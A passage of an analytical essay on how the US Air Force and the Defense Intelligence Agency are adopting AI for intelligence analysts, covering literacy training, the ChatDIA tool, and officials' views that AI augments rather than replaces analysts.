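The Air Force had begun moving in this direction before the report came out. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reports that David Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted leader, announced a plan on May 8 to teach every airman basic AI literacy. The plan would include the enlisted analysts of AF DCGS, whom RAND's certificates would reach only at a later stage. Basic literacy may not be enough for these analysts, because an airman who can learn to write a good prompt in an afternoon still needs years to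 learn enough about Chinese air defenses to notice that the answer is wrong. Obis's *Air Force lacks critical skills in digital fluency, data analysis* lists intelligence analysis among the service's critical skill gaps.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the whole US military, has also made basic AI training mandatory. War Room's *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces a September interview with Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer. To assist its analysts rather than replace them, the DIA uses commercial AI tools for slow administrative tasks and to help manage the enormous amount of data from modern battlefields. It started with quick successes, including an internal tool called ChatDIA, to overcome staff resistance to AI. Ledé had complained in 2021 that the Air Force couldn't get beyond its quick wins.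 The DIA could have the same problem, since a popular chatbot can win over skeptics and still leave the rest of the agency's work unchanged.

Kinney focuses mainly on the decision cycle, or how quickly commanders can understand a situation and act. RAND's 2021 team also cared about speed, but wanted analysts to have time for larger strategic questions. If AI saves an analyst two hours, that time can serve either goal, but an agency that judges itself by the speed of its decisions will probably use it for faster reporting.

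Other officials describe a similar division of labor. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports on a November panel with Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, and Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff. Hardiman said AI should augment people and is "not a replacement" for them. In his experience, it is most useful for relieving them of low-value work, although his examples came from personnel management and logistics. Damchik said automated target recognition had taken "a huge burden" off analysts who used to do the work by hand, which is the kind of relief RAND had expected in 2021.

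Damchik was far more skeptical about analysis. He said AI can speed up research and searches, but automated analysis "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community, because analysis is an art as well as a science. The Air Force's 2014 white paper had described analysis in almost the same words. Damchik's claim is too strong as a statement about the technology. Language models can already read a stack of reports, weigh competing explanations and draft an assessment, and calling the work an art doesn't show that a model can't do it. His claim is more defensible if he means that intelligence agencies don't yet let software reach a conclusion without an analyst who takes responsibility for it.
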